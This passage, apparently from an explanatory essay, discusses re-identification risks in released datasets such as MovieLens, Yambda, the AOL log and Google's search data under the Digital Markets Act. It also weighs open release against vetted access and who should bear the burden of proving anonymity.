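
MovieLens is a random sample of people with at least 20 ratings, and it records the time of each rating to the second. Its 32 million ratings span almost 29 years, an average of about two a minute, so anybody who knew the minute in which a person rated a film would have very few candidates left. If the times were rounded to the day, an average of about 3,000 ratings would share each date, though some of those would come from the same people. GroupLens could round the times and still list each person's ratings in order, which many recommenders need.

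The tags pose a smaller version of the AOL problem. Users can label films with any word or phrase, and the file links each tag to a user number. Most tags are harmless, but a publisher can't know in advance which phrases a user also uses elsewhere.

Yambda hides more by replacing track titles with numbers, giving times as offsets rounded to five seconds, and not revealing when the recording began. This blocks the simplest linkage attack, since a friend would remember a song's name and not its number. The protection may not last, because the release also includes track lengths, artist groupings and numerical summaries of the sound, which could help identify the tracks. Identifying them would reveal a lot, since the dataset has nearly 4,800 events per person, about 23 times the average in the Netflix file.

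The licences offer little protection against re-identification. GroupLens allows research use, asks for acknowledgement and requires permission for commercial use. Yandex chose Apache 2.0, a software licence that permits almost any use, including commercial use. Neither licence specifically forbids trying to identify people. Such a ban would give a publisher grounds to act against a company that openly tried to identify people, though it would not stop a determined attacker.

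Neither the MovieLens notes nor the Yambda paper reports a re-identification test. The omission is especially striking for MovieLens, because Frankowski's team tested an earlier version of its data in 2006 and identified a large proportion of the site's forum users. Such a check is possible, since the team that released the synthetic Topics API data compared its re-identification risk with that of the real data.

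### Search data that Google must share

Publishers of ratings choose how to anonymise them, but regulators are involved in that choice for Google's search data. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to offer rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms. Google must anonymise any personal data included, but the article does not specify how.

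Google's first scheme shared only queries that at least 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, complained that this left out about 99% of queries and so made the data nearly useless to rivals. Google has argued that wider sharing would endanger its users' privacy.

The AOL log gives some support to both views. Most of its distinct queries were rare, so a rule that kept only whole queries entered by at least 30 people would have deleted them. The rule would also have deleted nearly all of Thelma Arnold's identifying searches.

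The thresholds that Rijo reported in 2026, such as the 50-person minimum for each word, are a compromise. Applying a minimum to each word keeps far more of the data than applying it to whole queries, because unusual combinations of common words remain. If the thresholds take effect in 2027 as expected, they will set numerical rules for anonymisation, as the US health rules did for birth dates and ZIP codes.

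They don't guarantee anonymity under the GDPR's test, because a combination of common words can still describe one person. The risk depends largely on whether a rival can link searches by the same user, as anyone could in the AOL log.

### Open release and vetted access

Giving data only to researchers who sign a contract, as Netflix promised the FTC it would, lets the publisher know who has the data, forbid linking it to other sources and demand its deletion. The SRB judgment also favours this approach, since a company can assess whether one named recipient could re-identify people.

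A data-sharing contract protects privacy only if the recipient follows it. The CNIL found that IQVIA had not kept to the conditions of its authorisations. Giving data to a university lab under a signed agreement, without inspections, may be no safer than posting it for download. A contract also can't stop a researcher from recognising a friend's record by accident, or a laptop from being stolen.

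Vetting hinders research. More than 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, and no company would have checked them all. A vetted contest would probably have been limited to a few dozen established groups. Open files also let anyone repeat a published experiment, and MovieLens has stayed useful for so long mainly because everyone can test new methods on the same ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov themselves called the dampening of research the "worst possible outcome" of privacy studies.

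Publishers can combine open release with controlled access. They could release an open file of popular items with coarse dates, or one with differentially private statistics, and let approved researchers run programs on the full records inside the company's own systems, taking out only the results. This is less convenient than publishing the full records, but a publisher can't undo that release.

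Consent is another option, and US law has made it easier to obtain. Since 2013 the VPPA has let video companies collect consent online and in advance for a set period, as long as the request is separate from other terms and customers can withdraw. A contest using data from 50,000 volunteers would have been smaller than the Netflix Prize, and its organisers would have had to warn the volunteers that someone might identify them.

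### Who should have to prove what

Narayanan and Shmatikov want companies to show that nobody can link their data to individuals. The ordinary-person test instead puts almost all of the burden on the viewer. In Solomon, the viewer lost before anyone had to produce evidence, because she had not plausibly alleged that an ordinary person could identify her, even though both sides accepted that Facebook could.

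Two lawyers writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, defend this arrangement. They argue that a company can find out what it is sending but can't know what every recipient can work out from it. They warn that if companies were liable for what recipients work out, at $2,500 per violation, ordinary analytics and fraud checks could become illegal, and sites might remove their videos or put consent requests on every page. This is a serious objection to making companies liable for every message their websites send.

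That argument is much weaker for a dataset, because a company doesn't have to publish one to keep its website running and can take months to examine the file first. The company can also assume that a public file will reach everyone, so it doesn't need to know who the individual recipients are.

European law starts closer to Narayanan and Shmatikov's position. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it follows the rules, and in its opinion on AI models the EDPB asks developers for documents and test results. But data counts as anonymous if no one is "reasonably likely" to identify the people in it. This is easier to meet than a requirement to prove that re-identification is impossible, which no publisher of detailed ratings could do.

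A workable rule would require the publisher to run the known attacks on its own file before release and publish the results, including those for its most exposed customers. Only the publisher can do this properly, because it can check every match against its own customer list, as Netflix or AOL could have done. Outside researchers have often been unable to confirm their matches.
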